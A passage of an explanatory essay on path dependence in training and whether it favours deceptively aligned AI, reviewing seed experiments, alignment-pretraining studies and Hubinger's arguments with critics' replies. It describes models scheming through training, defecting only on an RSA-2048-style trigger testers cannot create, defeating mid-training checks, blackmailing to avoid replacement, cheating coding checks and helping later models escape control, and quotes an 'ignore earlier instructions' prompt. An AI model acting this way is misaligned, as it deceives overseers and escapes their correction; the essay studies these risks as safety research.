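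Ramanauskas and Şimşek redesigned the objects and simplified the maze, which cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent and let them train over 1,000 agents. In most experiments, 100 agents differed only in their seed and were tested on the same 1,000 levels. To separate goals from skill, they measured how long the agents took to reach an object. Trained agents averaged about 4 steps, while random agents averaged 96. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% preference for one object as a complete preference.

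Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and were just as competent. With a green line in place of the red one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose a simpler explanation than the apparent switch from colour to shape. The agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that finds the yellow line through its red channel has difficulty seeing a green line, so it goes to the gem, while one that uses the green channel can see both.

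To test this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where a green line is invisible in the red channel. An agent that preferred green lines to red ones probably relied on the green channel, and should then also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second, so the colour channel seems to be an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

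This result complicates the idea of a behavioural objective. Two agents might both "want" a yellow line and differ only in how they recognize one. They would still make different choices, so under the conflict test they would have different goals. This distinction may not matter for predicting behaviour, but arguments that separate goals from perception depend on it.

When the agents trained on a red line instead, Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no such variation, because only one channel contained the line. But in a test with a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly, which is close to the largest possible spread for two outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

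Researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and searched the results for outliers. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. A single case in 512 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.005% and 1.1%. If the rate is one in 512, an experimenter would need about 1,530 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent.

These experiments show that the seed can change what an agent competently pursues. We can't tell from them which random choice is responsible, because the seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, and the agents' own actions shaped their later data. The goals are also simple visual targets, so the results give little evidence about whether a language model's seed could affect something like honesty.

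### Pretraining on stories about AI

Experiments with language models have mostly changed the content of the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems makes it behave the same way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems made aligned choices in one model's documents and misaligned choices in the other's.

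The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of these scenarios. Tice and colleagues based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no matching documents for them. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
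|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO, but a difference from pretraining remained. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned documents.

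The model trained with misaligned documents had the highest rate before post-training but ended with a lower rate than the model trained with ordinary data. Measurements before post-training would therefore have predicted which model ended up best but not which ended up worst. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

Each condition had only one run, and the error bars cover variation across prompt wordings, not seeds. Adding documents throughout pretraining also reshuffled the rest of the data, so the order changed along with the content. The 25-point gap between the models with aligned documents and with ordinary data is probably too large to be due to the seed. The 6-point gap between misaligned documents and ordinary data is less certain, because Fraser and colleagues saw differences of up to 9 points between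 seeds in a different safety test.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for a model trained with the aligned documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% for one trained with them only at the end. But the first model had trained on about ten times as many synthetic tokens. In a closer comparison, two models trained on the same 500 million synthetic tokens, one over the last 9% of its base training and the other in an extra stage that made up the last 1%. Before post-training, later insertion had a larger effect. The extra stage also included 500 million tokens of repeated ordinary data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of order either.

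In these scenarios, a model states what an AI assistant would do, and its answer has no consequences. Like conflict tests, the scenarios offer two tempting options, but they measure stated choices. Tice and colleagues describe their results as propensities rather than the ability to carry out a misaligned plan.

A follow-up study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), suggests that this limitation matters. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on the same amount of the misaligned ones. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then received the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might have obscured the effect.

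On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the copies ranked as expected. The copy trained on aligned documents gave the best answers, and the copy trained on misaligned documents gave the worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook scenarios. In a broader set of conversation tests, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on all but two. The aligned copy did better in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy with no extra documents.

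The researchers also gave the models tasks in which they could act, including coding problems with no honest solution, so any model that passed the automatic checks must have cheated. Averaged over all these tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly. These tests come closer to measuring an objective than the scenarios do, since they show what a model does when following a rule would keep it from succeeding. The results give no sign that the documents had instilled a general goal of behaving well or badly.

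OpenAI varied the content but not its order, and did one run per condition. It is also unclear why training on documents about misaligned AI sometimes improved behaviour. The researchers suggest that any documents on the subject might make safety more prominent to the model. They add that the documents might have made the models better at recognizing tests, an effect they did not control for. If so, a higher score would not mean a better objective.

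The amount of training material probably affects how long such differences last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 5 million tokens of documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. Tice and colleagues had used roughly a thousand times as many tokens. The model scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, while a copy trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%, although the copy had only about 0.19 million tokens of relevant text. The documents' advantage had disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Another language model judged the answers to 26 questions, so this study also measured stated values.

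### Putting the stages in a different order

Post-training usually has several stages, and developers can choose their order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared five sequences that all began with SFT. One used only SFT, one added DPO, one added GRPO, and two added both in opposite orders. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same question and favours those with higher rewards.

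The training data came from opinion surveys. For each question, Liu and colleagues took the most common answer in each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept only questions where these answers differed. They varied the share of examples that matched the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then measured the model's preference by

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

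where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that matched each group. A model amplifies an imbalance if, for example, 70% of its training examples favour one group but its agreement with that group is 85%.

All five sequences amplified imbalances on questions covered in training. The amplification was weakest when DPO came before GRPO, and amplification appeared again with other seeds. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order matters. However, only the last stage used unbalanced data, so reversing DPO and GRPO also changed which method learned from that data, which could explain the difference. The two-stage sequences support this explanation, since SFT followed by GRPO also amplified less than SFT followed by DPO. A cleaner comparison would use the same unbalanced data in every stage, so that only the order of the methods changed.

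Another experiment asked whether models with similar final preferences could differ because of their histories. Liu and colleagues tried to make the models switch to the other group's answers. One method was a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing answer. Another partly reversed the weight changes from the last training stage. For two-stage models that ended up favouring Democratic answers, these were the shares of answers that switched:

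| Preference after the first stage | Switched after the prompt | Switched after partly undoing the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The results in the last column are unsurprising, because undoing part of a stage that turned a Republican preference into a Democratic one should bring back some of the old preference. The prompt had less effect on models that had started with a clear preference, even the opposite one, than on models that had started neutral. As with the refusals that Lu and colleagues measured, models that behaved similarly at one point could still respond differently later.

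The groups in this experiment may differ in their final training data as well as in their starting points. Moving a model away from a Republican preference takes strongly Democratic data, while a neutral model needs less. The experiment also measured stated preferences, and a model that gives the usual Democratic answer to a survey question need not act to bring about the policies that Democrats favour.

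### Seeds and hidden goals in language models

No one seems to have repeated a language model's full training with several seeds and tested every copy for a hidden goal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models with two seeds each, but they looked for hostile or power-seeking answers, which don't establish that a model has a goal. Baines and colleagues tested for conflicting goals but used only one seed per condition in most of their experiments.

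Their dispatch task could be adapted for this purpose. An experimenter could train many copies of a model on assignments where the charter and the lowest price lead to the same choice, without favouring either in midtraining, and then count how many copies follow each when the two conflict. Repeating only the last stage of training would take little compute but would measure only the variation from randomness in that stage. Repeating every stage would take a lot of compute, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end GPU. Testing each copy several times, at several prices, would help distinguish copies with different goals from copies with no firm preference.

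Looking for a hidden goal would be harder still, because the experimenter would also need tests that the model doesn't recognize, or a reliable way to find the goal inside the network. Researchers could first plant a known goal in some copies and check whether their method finds it. Success would show that the method can detect that kind of goal, but an unplanted goal might look different.

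## Which definition each alignment argument needs

Even with a reliable test for hidden goals, a researcher would still have to choose which models to test and what to compare them with, depending on the argument they want to check. Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk and the post he wrote with Vivek Hebbar contain six arguments that rely on path dependence or its absence. Two estimate how likely deceptive alignment is. The other four are about what developers could do: inspect a model partway through training, correct it early, count on other laboratories getting similar results, or build a preference for safe models into the training process.

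### Three models that behave the same

Both arguments in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* start from the demanding assumption that developers have trained the model on so many difficult cases, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved, that only a model that fully understands what they want can do well. Hubinger defines training as lasting until the model first has the chance to do something catastrophic that nobody could correct in time, so it can include a long period of ordinary use.

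Hubinger then compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever an outside source specifies, such as the developers' instructions. He compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which works only if that is its mother. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well to get through training.

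Because all three behave the same way in training, the outcome in both arguments is the learned objective.

### A goal that stops changing

Under high path dependence, Hubinger's case for deceptive alignment has four steps:

1. Early in training, the model learns a proxy, a goal that only roughly matches the intended one, such as going right in CoinRun.
2. Before the proxy has become exact, the model learns how its training works and what the developers want.
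3. Gradient descent turns the proxy into a long-term goal. Good behaviour in training is then a means to that goal, so the model performs as well as its understanding of the developers' wishes allows.
4. From then on, any long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour in training. The goal no longer affects the loss, so it stops changing, apart from small effects of regularization.

Hubinger expects step 2 because improvements to the proxy bring diminishing returns, and because most of the early gains on a hard task come from learning about the world. He expects step 3 because, he claims, extending the proxy's time horizon is one simple change, while the alternative, making the model aim directly at what the developers want, takes a long series of small corrections.

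This argument compares a run with its own earlier state and does not require two runs to differ. It needs a measure of persistence, the probability that the goal a model has when it comes to understand its training is still there at the end. The spread reveals little about persistence. In the one-weight model, the spread is practically zero both when the starting weights have mean 7.9 and when they have mean 0 and the temporary tilt is applied, but persistence is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. If a positive weight stood for a misaligned goal, all the runs in the first case would be misaligned because an early goal had lasted, and rerunning the process with new seeds would never reveal that.

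The argument would fail if goals kept changing after the model understood its training. Hubinger proposed an experiment on this in *Sticky goals* (2022). It starts with an agent that has learned a complex goal, such as building houses out of diamond, in a simulated world. He wrote that if the goal turned out not to be sticky, the reason might be that essentially nothing in training is sticky.

His later work on "sleeper agents", language models with a deliberately planted dangerous behaviour, bears on only part of the argument. He explained in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, that the project focused on what happens after such a behaviour has emerged. A planted behaviour that survives safety training is some evidence for step 4, but not for steps 1 to 3, which are about how a model would develop a deceptive goal that nobody planted.

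### Whether gradient descent takes that path

David Johnston, commenting on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, questioned whether Hubinger's assumptions produce path dependence. He understood the assumptions to be that each training step lowers the loss over all the training data, and that training never moves a model between states with equal loss. He argued that, under these assumptions, the result depends on which data the model sees but not on their order.

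Johnston is right about data order, but gradient flow in the one-weight model satisfies both assumptions, and its final weight still depends entirely on the starting weight. The training examples in that model are all identical, so their order cannot matter. Hubinger's argument requires the proxy to last, which can happen even when data order has no effect.

Step 3 is more doubtful. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith points out that SGD cannot jump from one goal to another, because it makes tiny changes that each have to improve the reward. Hubinger's example is a model that cares about gold coins in the current episode (one round of training) and comes to care about gold coins forever. Suppose the earliest chance to escape oversight is 10,000 episodes away. A model that cares about the next two episodes instead of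 one still has no reason to cooperate with training for the sake of that chance, so the small change doesn't improve the reward. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a smooth route, since a network with very many weights offers many directions to move in, but he considers the objection relatively strong.

In a comment under the talk, Robert Kirk, who had also questioned the idea of a single path-dependent "world", doubted that training can easily make a model's goals long-term. A proxy goal can depend on time. For example, a model might learn to start wrapping up its work towards the end of an episode, and it is unclear what the long-term version of that goal would be. Kirk also questioned whether a model would ever understand the intended goal much better than it pursues it. He argued that the model probably learns about that goal because it is useful as a target, in which case its understanding and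 its target improve together, leaving no gap between them that could lead to deception.

Even if SGD could find a deceptive goal, another goal might be closer to the model's current one. Carlsmith points out that so many long-term goals would motivate deception that one is probably near the model's current goal. But he also points out that training has already been pushing the model towards the intended goal. A model that has learned to collect round gold things in the current episode needs only a small correction to collect gold coins in that episode, and that may well be a smaller change than coming to care about round gold things forever.

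### Which comes first, understanding or goals

David Wheaton, another commenter under the talk, agrees with Hubinger that the order of events matters but argues that the likely order makes deception improbable. On his account, a deceptively aligned model needs four properties: it pursues goals, its goals extend beyond the current episode, it has a concept of the goal its developers are training it on, and it knows it is a model in training (situational awareness).

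Wheaton's main point is that pretraining on text gives a language model concepts relevant to the intended goal, such as following directions and respecting ethical limits, before it has any goals, except perhaps predicting the next word. When fine-tuning begins to produce goals, the gradient can point them at a concept the model already has. The concept may be slightly wrong, but a model that pursues its own flawed version of the intended goal has no separate goal to hide, so later training can keep correcting it. Deception becomes possible only if the model acquires a different, long-term goal before it adopts its version of the intended one.

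He adds that long-term goals and situational awareness are useful for deception only in combination, so neither should develop for the sake of the other. A toy formula makes this clearer. Let a be the model's awareness and g the reach of its goals, and suppose that deception brings a benefit of ag while caring about the future costs cg, because it distracts from the current episode. The net benefit is

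(a − c)g,

and extending the goals pays only once a exceeds c. Wheaton's point holds as long as awareness stays low. But awareness can grow for other reasons, and Hubinger gives one: a model that acts in the world makes better plans if it knows what it is. Carlsmith's objection then gives Wheaton a further reply. If deception brings no benefit until the goals reach past the end of training, a slightly longer horizon is a pure cost however aware the model is.

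Wheaton and Hubinger both start from the fact that a pretrained model knows a lot about the world before fine-tuning shapes its goals. They disagree about the easiest way to improve a model that understands the intended goal better than it pursues it. Wheaton thinks the easiest way is to point the model at the concept it already has. Hubinger thinks it is hard to make such a pointer exact, and that a long-term proxy goal reaches the same performance sooner. A better test than comparing seeds would teach some copies of a model the concept and then a proxy goal, teach other copies the two in reverse order, keep the total training the same, and compare the goals the copies end up pursuing. Comparing seeds would not settle the disagreement.

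Wheaton puts the chance of deceptive alignment by default below 1% for the first transformative AI systems. Hubinger, in the comments under his own talk, put it at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely, though he asked readers not to take the number too seriously. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Wheaton assumes pretraining on text followed by training on human feedback, and says his argument may not cover areas with little pretraining data, such as robotics.

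Wheaton's argument also depends on persistence. If later training replaces whatever goal a model acquires first, a good early goal gives no protection. A finding that goals keep changing would therefore count against Wheaton's argument as much as against Hubinger's.

### The simplest model that does well

Hubinger's other case for deceptive alignment assumes low path dependence, so one only has to compare finished models and ask which is simplest. He treats each as a model of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. All three kinds of model need the same understanding and the same planning ability, so only the goal makes a difference. If every extra bit of description halves a model's probability, the odds of a deceptive model over an aligned one are

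2^(K_aligned − K_deceptive),

where K is the length of the goal's description in bits. An internally aligned model has to contain a full description of what the developers want. A corrigibly aligned one has to contain an exact pointer to it. A deceptive model can make do with something like "gold coins, for ever", which stays the same length however complicated the developers' wishes are. A difference of 10 bits would favour deception by about a thousand to one.

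Kirk objected that a deceptive model also needs the intended goal, because it has to work out how to behave in training. Its model of the world must contain a description of that goal and some way of referring to it. An aligned model could use the same reference as its goal, and the difference in length between the two models might nearly disappear. In the talk, Hubinger had said that a deceptive model can work out what its developers want while it runs, so the weights need not contain the answer. But a corrigible model could presumably do the same.

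Deceptive models also need extra computation, for example to decide to play along in training. Among arguments based only on the properties of finished models, Carlsmith regards this as the main one against expecting deception. Hubinger agrees that a bias towards fast models would make deception less likely, but doubts that developers will want one. He cites experiments on machine translation in which networks barely large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

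This argument requires runs to converge on the same kind of objective, as well as on similar loss, but they need not share the exact objective. Suppose a training process picks at random among 1,001 equally simple models, of which 1,000 are deceptive, each with a different goal, and one is aligned. It produces a deceptive model 99.9% of the time, although two runs share a goal only about 0.1% of the time. Hubinger's first version of the argument, which counts the models of each kind, allows for this. The argument would fail if runs that fit the data equally well often split between deceptive and aligned models, or if the odds depended on something other than simplicity.

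Another reader of the talk asked why a proxy forming, the model learning about training, and the proxy becoming long-term would lead to deception only when path dependence is high. Someone replied that SGD could still reach an aligned model from there if aligned models made up a large enough share of the possibilities. That reply works if low path dependence means that late training overrides early training, as the tilt does, but not if it only means that different runs agree. With a mean of 7.9, all the runs of the one-weight model agree because they follow the same kind of path, and the path still explains where they end.

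Carlsmith describes two ways late training might override the path. SGD might first build a schemer (his word for a deceptively aligned model) and then gradually turn it into a model that simply seeks reward, because the schemer's extra reasoning makes it slower. Or it might build the reward-seeker first and gradually turn it into a schemer, because schemers can have simpler goals. Carlsmith's best guess is that a direct comparison of finished models favours the ones that don't scheme. The likeliest route to scheming is then a goal that arises early and persists, so he considers scheming more likely if the path matters. Hubinger expects deception whether or not the path matters, and only his explanation changes.

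### Checking a model halfway

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* sets out the remaining arguments, which are about what developers can do. Suppose researchers can read a model's goals while it is still fairly simple but not once it becomes more capable. If important properties persist, they can check the model partway through training and trust that the result still holds at the end. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of a model trained to answer questions, where some future method can confirm that the model answers honestly, but only while it is below a certain level of intelligence.

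The argument for checking a model's objective partway through training requires high mid-run predictability for the objective and, above all, that models that pass the check stay good. Suppose that 20 out of 100 runs end with a bad goal, 15 of those already have it at the halfway check, and no run loses a bad goal afterwards. Rejecting the 15 runs that fail the check leaves 85, of which five go bad, so the risk falls from 20% to about 6%. A laboratory that can afford only one large run would have to estimate these numbers from smaller models.

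A late change in models that passed the check would undercut the argument. Hebbar and Hubinger worry in particular that general-purpose reasoning circuits could develop late in training and wipe out many earlier circuits, because the general-purpose circuits handle more cases with fewer parts.

Hubinger's own account of deception also limits when a check could work. The routes to corrigible and deceptive alignment both begin with a rough proxy and a growing understanding of training. They separate only when the proxy is replaced by a pointer, which leads to corrigible alignment, or becomes a long-term goal, which leads to deceptive alignment. A check before that point would find a harmless-looking proxy in every run. The proxy might predict which goal a deceptive model would end up with, but not whether the model will be deceptive. After the routes separate, the model may try to defeat the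 check. A useful check would therefore have to come after the separation but before any such attempt, and nobody knows how long that interval would be.

### Correcting a model early

Hubinger proposes using early inspection to guide training. While the model has only a rough proxy, it isn't hiding anything, and developers could improve the proxy before deception becomes worthwhile. He is much less hopeful about later corrections. If developers set a trap, catch a model misbehaving and train it not to misbehave, he expects the easiest change is for the model to become more cautious about when to defect.

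Early correction works only if an intervention changes the objective and the change survives the rest of training. Predictability doesn't guarantee this, since a property can be easy to predict because it is hard to change. For example, once a run has settled at w = +1, the sign of w is easy to predict, but a small push has no lasting effect on it. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a similar failure, in which extra training halfway through creates only "shallow patches" that later training erases.

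Only the stronger claim, that intervening early works better than intervening later, requires separating the effect of timing from the effect of content. The experiments on refusals and on alignment pretraining show effects that outlast some later training, but they measured refusals and stated choices. In the one refusal experiment that swapped the order of the data, the later text had more influence.

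Carlsmith also regards training before situational awareness as a promising way to shape a model's goals, because a model that doesn't know it is in training can't pretend to cooperate. But developers may not think of every goal they need to rule out. They also may not know when awareness begins, and a pretrained model may already be close to it. Dangerous goals can also develop later, for example when a capable model reflects on what it wants and settles on an ambitious reading of an ambiguous goal. In that case, an early correction could last as intended and still not prevent the problem.

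### Similar recipes in different laboratories

If one laboratory produces a model with good goals, others may hope to get the same result from a similar recipe. That works only if the learned objective is insensitive to small changes in hyperparameters and implementation. Low spread between seeds doesn't guarantee this. If every run of the one-weight model starts at 2, all runs with the same step size reach the same solution, but raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 sends them all to the other solution.

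Hebbar and Hubinger expect alignment to be more sensitive to such changes than capabilities are. That would be the worst case, because a laboratory's model would perform as well as the original and the developers would have no sign that its goals were different. They also mention the more hopeful possibility that alignment and capabilities are closely linked, in which case a change that damages one will also damage the other, and the developers will notice.

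Consistency also makes laboratories more likely to fail together. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one model is misaligned is 41%. If all five laboratories always get the same result, that chance falls to 10%, but any misalignment affects all five models. Carlsmith expects models trained in similar ways, even by different laboratories, to have values much closer to each other's than to a given human's. He finds this one of the more worrying possibilities. A misaligned model might then help a later one escape human control because they have the same values, without any agreement between them.

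### Choosing the bias in advance

Some researchers hope to build into training a known prior that favours non-deceptive models. Candidates include the circuit prior, which penalizes the number of parts in a computation; the speed prior, which penalizes running time; and the Solomonoff prior, which penalizes program length. If training followed such a prior closely, theorists could work out which models training favours without simulating any runs.

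This argument needs what Hebbar and Hubinger call a closed-form inductive bias, in which the properties of a finished solution determine how often training finds it. Different runs don't need to agree, since a process that drew models at random from a known prior would be ideal. The argument would fail if training found some solutions far more often than others that are equally likely under the prior. This could happen if no training path leads to a simple solution, or if features that develop faster fit the data first and leave no gradient toward it.

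The two solutions of the one-weight model, +1 and -1, have the same loss, size and curvature (8 at each). A prior based on those properties gives them equal odds, but drawing starting weights from a distribution with mean 2 makes +1 far more likely. So a solution's distance from where training begins may also matter, and it is harder to design around than size or speed.

| Argument | What varies | Outcome | What it needs | What would undercut it |
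|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early proxy becomes a deceptive goal | Nothing has to vary between runs | Objective | Persistence once the model understands training | Goals that keep changing after that point |
| Simplicity favours deception | Random causes and early training | Kind of objective, deceptive or not | Low spread, with odds set by simplicity | Runs with equal loss that often split between the two kinds |
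| A check halfway holds at the end | Random causes | Objective | High mid-run predictability | Late changes in models that passed |
| Early correction works | An intervention | Objective | A lasting intervention effect | Later training that erases the change |
| Similar laboratories get similar models | Hyperparameters and implementation | Objective | Low sensitivity | Small changes that alter goals but not capabilities |
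| Developers can build in a known prior | The prior they choose | Objective | Odds that follow from finished solutions | Equally favoured solutions found at very different rates |

### How Hubinger's evidence fits

None of the evidence Hubinger cited measures an objective. Its other gaps differ from case to case.

He offered the fine-tuned copies of BERT as evidence for high path dependence. Those copies shared their pretraining but varied widely in off-distribution behaviour, whereas his argument for a high-path-dependence world requires persistence within a run. Juneja and colleagues came closer to showing such persistence when they found that copies well inside one low-loss region moved deeper into it during fine-tuning, but what persisted was a strategy for comparing sentences. The BERT result is more useful as a warning about the simplicity argument, because it shows that runs can reach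 similar loss and still follow different rules.

Hubinger's comparison assumes that runs have the same training performance, but the reinforcement learning runs differ in theirs. The maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained fit the question better, because the seed affected what competent agents pursued. However, comparing the finished agents shows only how much they vary, not whether an agent's early preference lasted.

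Hubinger also mentioned a paper on how researchers can make a method look better than it is by picking the best of several runs. Carlsmith identifies it as a 2018 paper by Reimers and Gurevych, which found that test performance can differ between repeated runs. Jordan's measurements on image classifiers showed that such differences are partly luck with the test examples. They are also very different from differences in goals.

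Hubinger cited grokking as evidence of low path dependence. The usual grokking tasks are arithmetic, with one correct answer to every question, so all networks that generalize perfectly must behave alike. But deceptive and aligned models differ exactly where the training task allows more than one answer. A listener at the talk also reported that grokking in Hubinger's example disappears without weight decay, a common regularizer that keeps the weights small. Hubinger agreed that weight decay was probably responsible, though he thought that without it there might be too little gradient for anything to happen. Either way, a single hyperparameter can determine whether the network ever finds the general algorithm, so grokking is poor evidence that different laboratories would get consistent results. It is better evidence against relying on a check halfway through training, because an inspector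 who looked before the network changed algorithms would have seen the wrong one.

Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling fits the simplicity argument best, because it bears directly on whether the probability of training producing a given model follows from a known prior. Carlsmith's point that random samples can disagree with each other weakens the simplicity argument less than it first seems to, because the argument still holds if the samples have different goals, as long as nearly all of them are deceptive.

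It is unclear how far this result extends. Hubinger measures the disadvantage of aligned models in bits and says he doesn't know whether it is nearer 10 or 10,000. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the two probabilities of a labelling usually differed by less than a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. An error of that size could change the conclusion if the disadvantage were two or three bits, but would hardly matter if it were 10,000. A million training runs also provide almost no evidence about outcomes much rarer than one in a million, or about 20 bits. The prior in the experiment is the random distribution of starting weights in a small network, and the experiment doesn't show whether that prior favours simple goals in a model capable of deception. A commenter under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* noted that large systems use AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay,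 instead of plain SGD, and that weight decay seems to be a strong part of the inductive bias.

### Leaving objectives out

Because objectives are so hard to measure, a definition could use off-distribution behaviour as the outcome instead. Harm comes from what a model does, and Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as sensitivity of behaviour. Off-distribution behaviour is also easier to compare, since there is no need to decide whether two maze agents have different goals or only see colours differently. The arguments about halfway checks, early corrections and similar laboratories would all still make sense with this outcome.

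Off-distribution behaviour has to be tested on particular inputs, and it may be impossible to produce the most dangerous ones in advance. A commenter under Hubinger's talk asked why researchers couldn't catch a deceptive model by testing it on inputs unlike its training data, where SGD no longer corrects it. Hubinger replied that the model could wait to defect until it was in a situation that it could recognize but testers could not create. He cited an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, based on RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its factors. A model could easily check whether an input contained the right factors and misbehave only then, but no tester could produce that input.

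A claim about an AI system's objective is useful because it helps predict what the system will do with options it didn't have before. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a system that learns to run a factory and later becomes capable enough to build a robot army. Until then, a system whose goal is to follow instructions and one whose goal is to maximize output may make all the same choices, so their past behaviour doesn't show what either would do with the new option.

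However, the prediction is only as good as the description of the goal. Researchers can test that description on cases they didn't use to arrive at it, as Baines and colleagues did with the charter clauses missing from their training examples.
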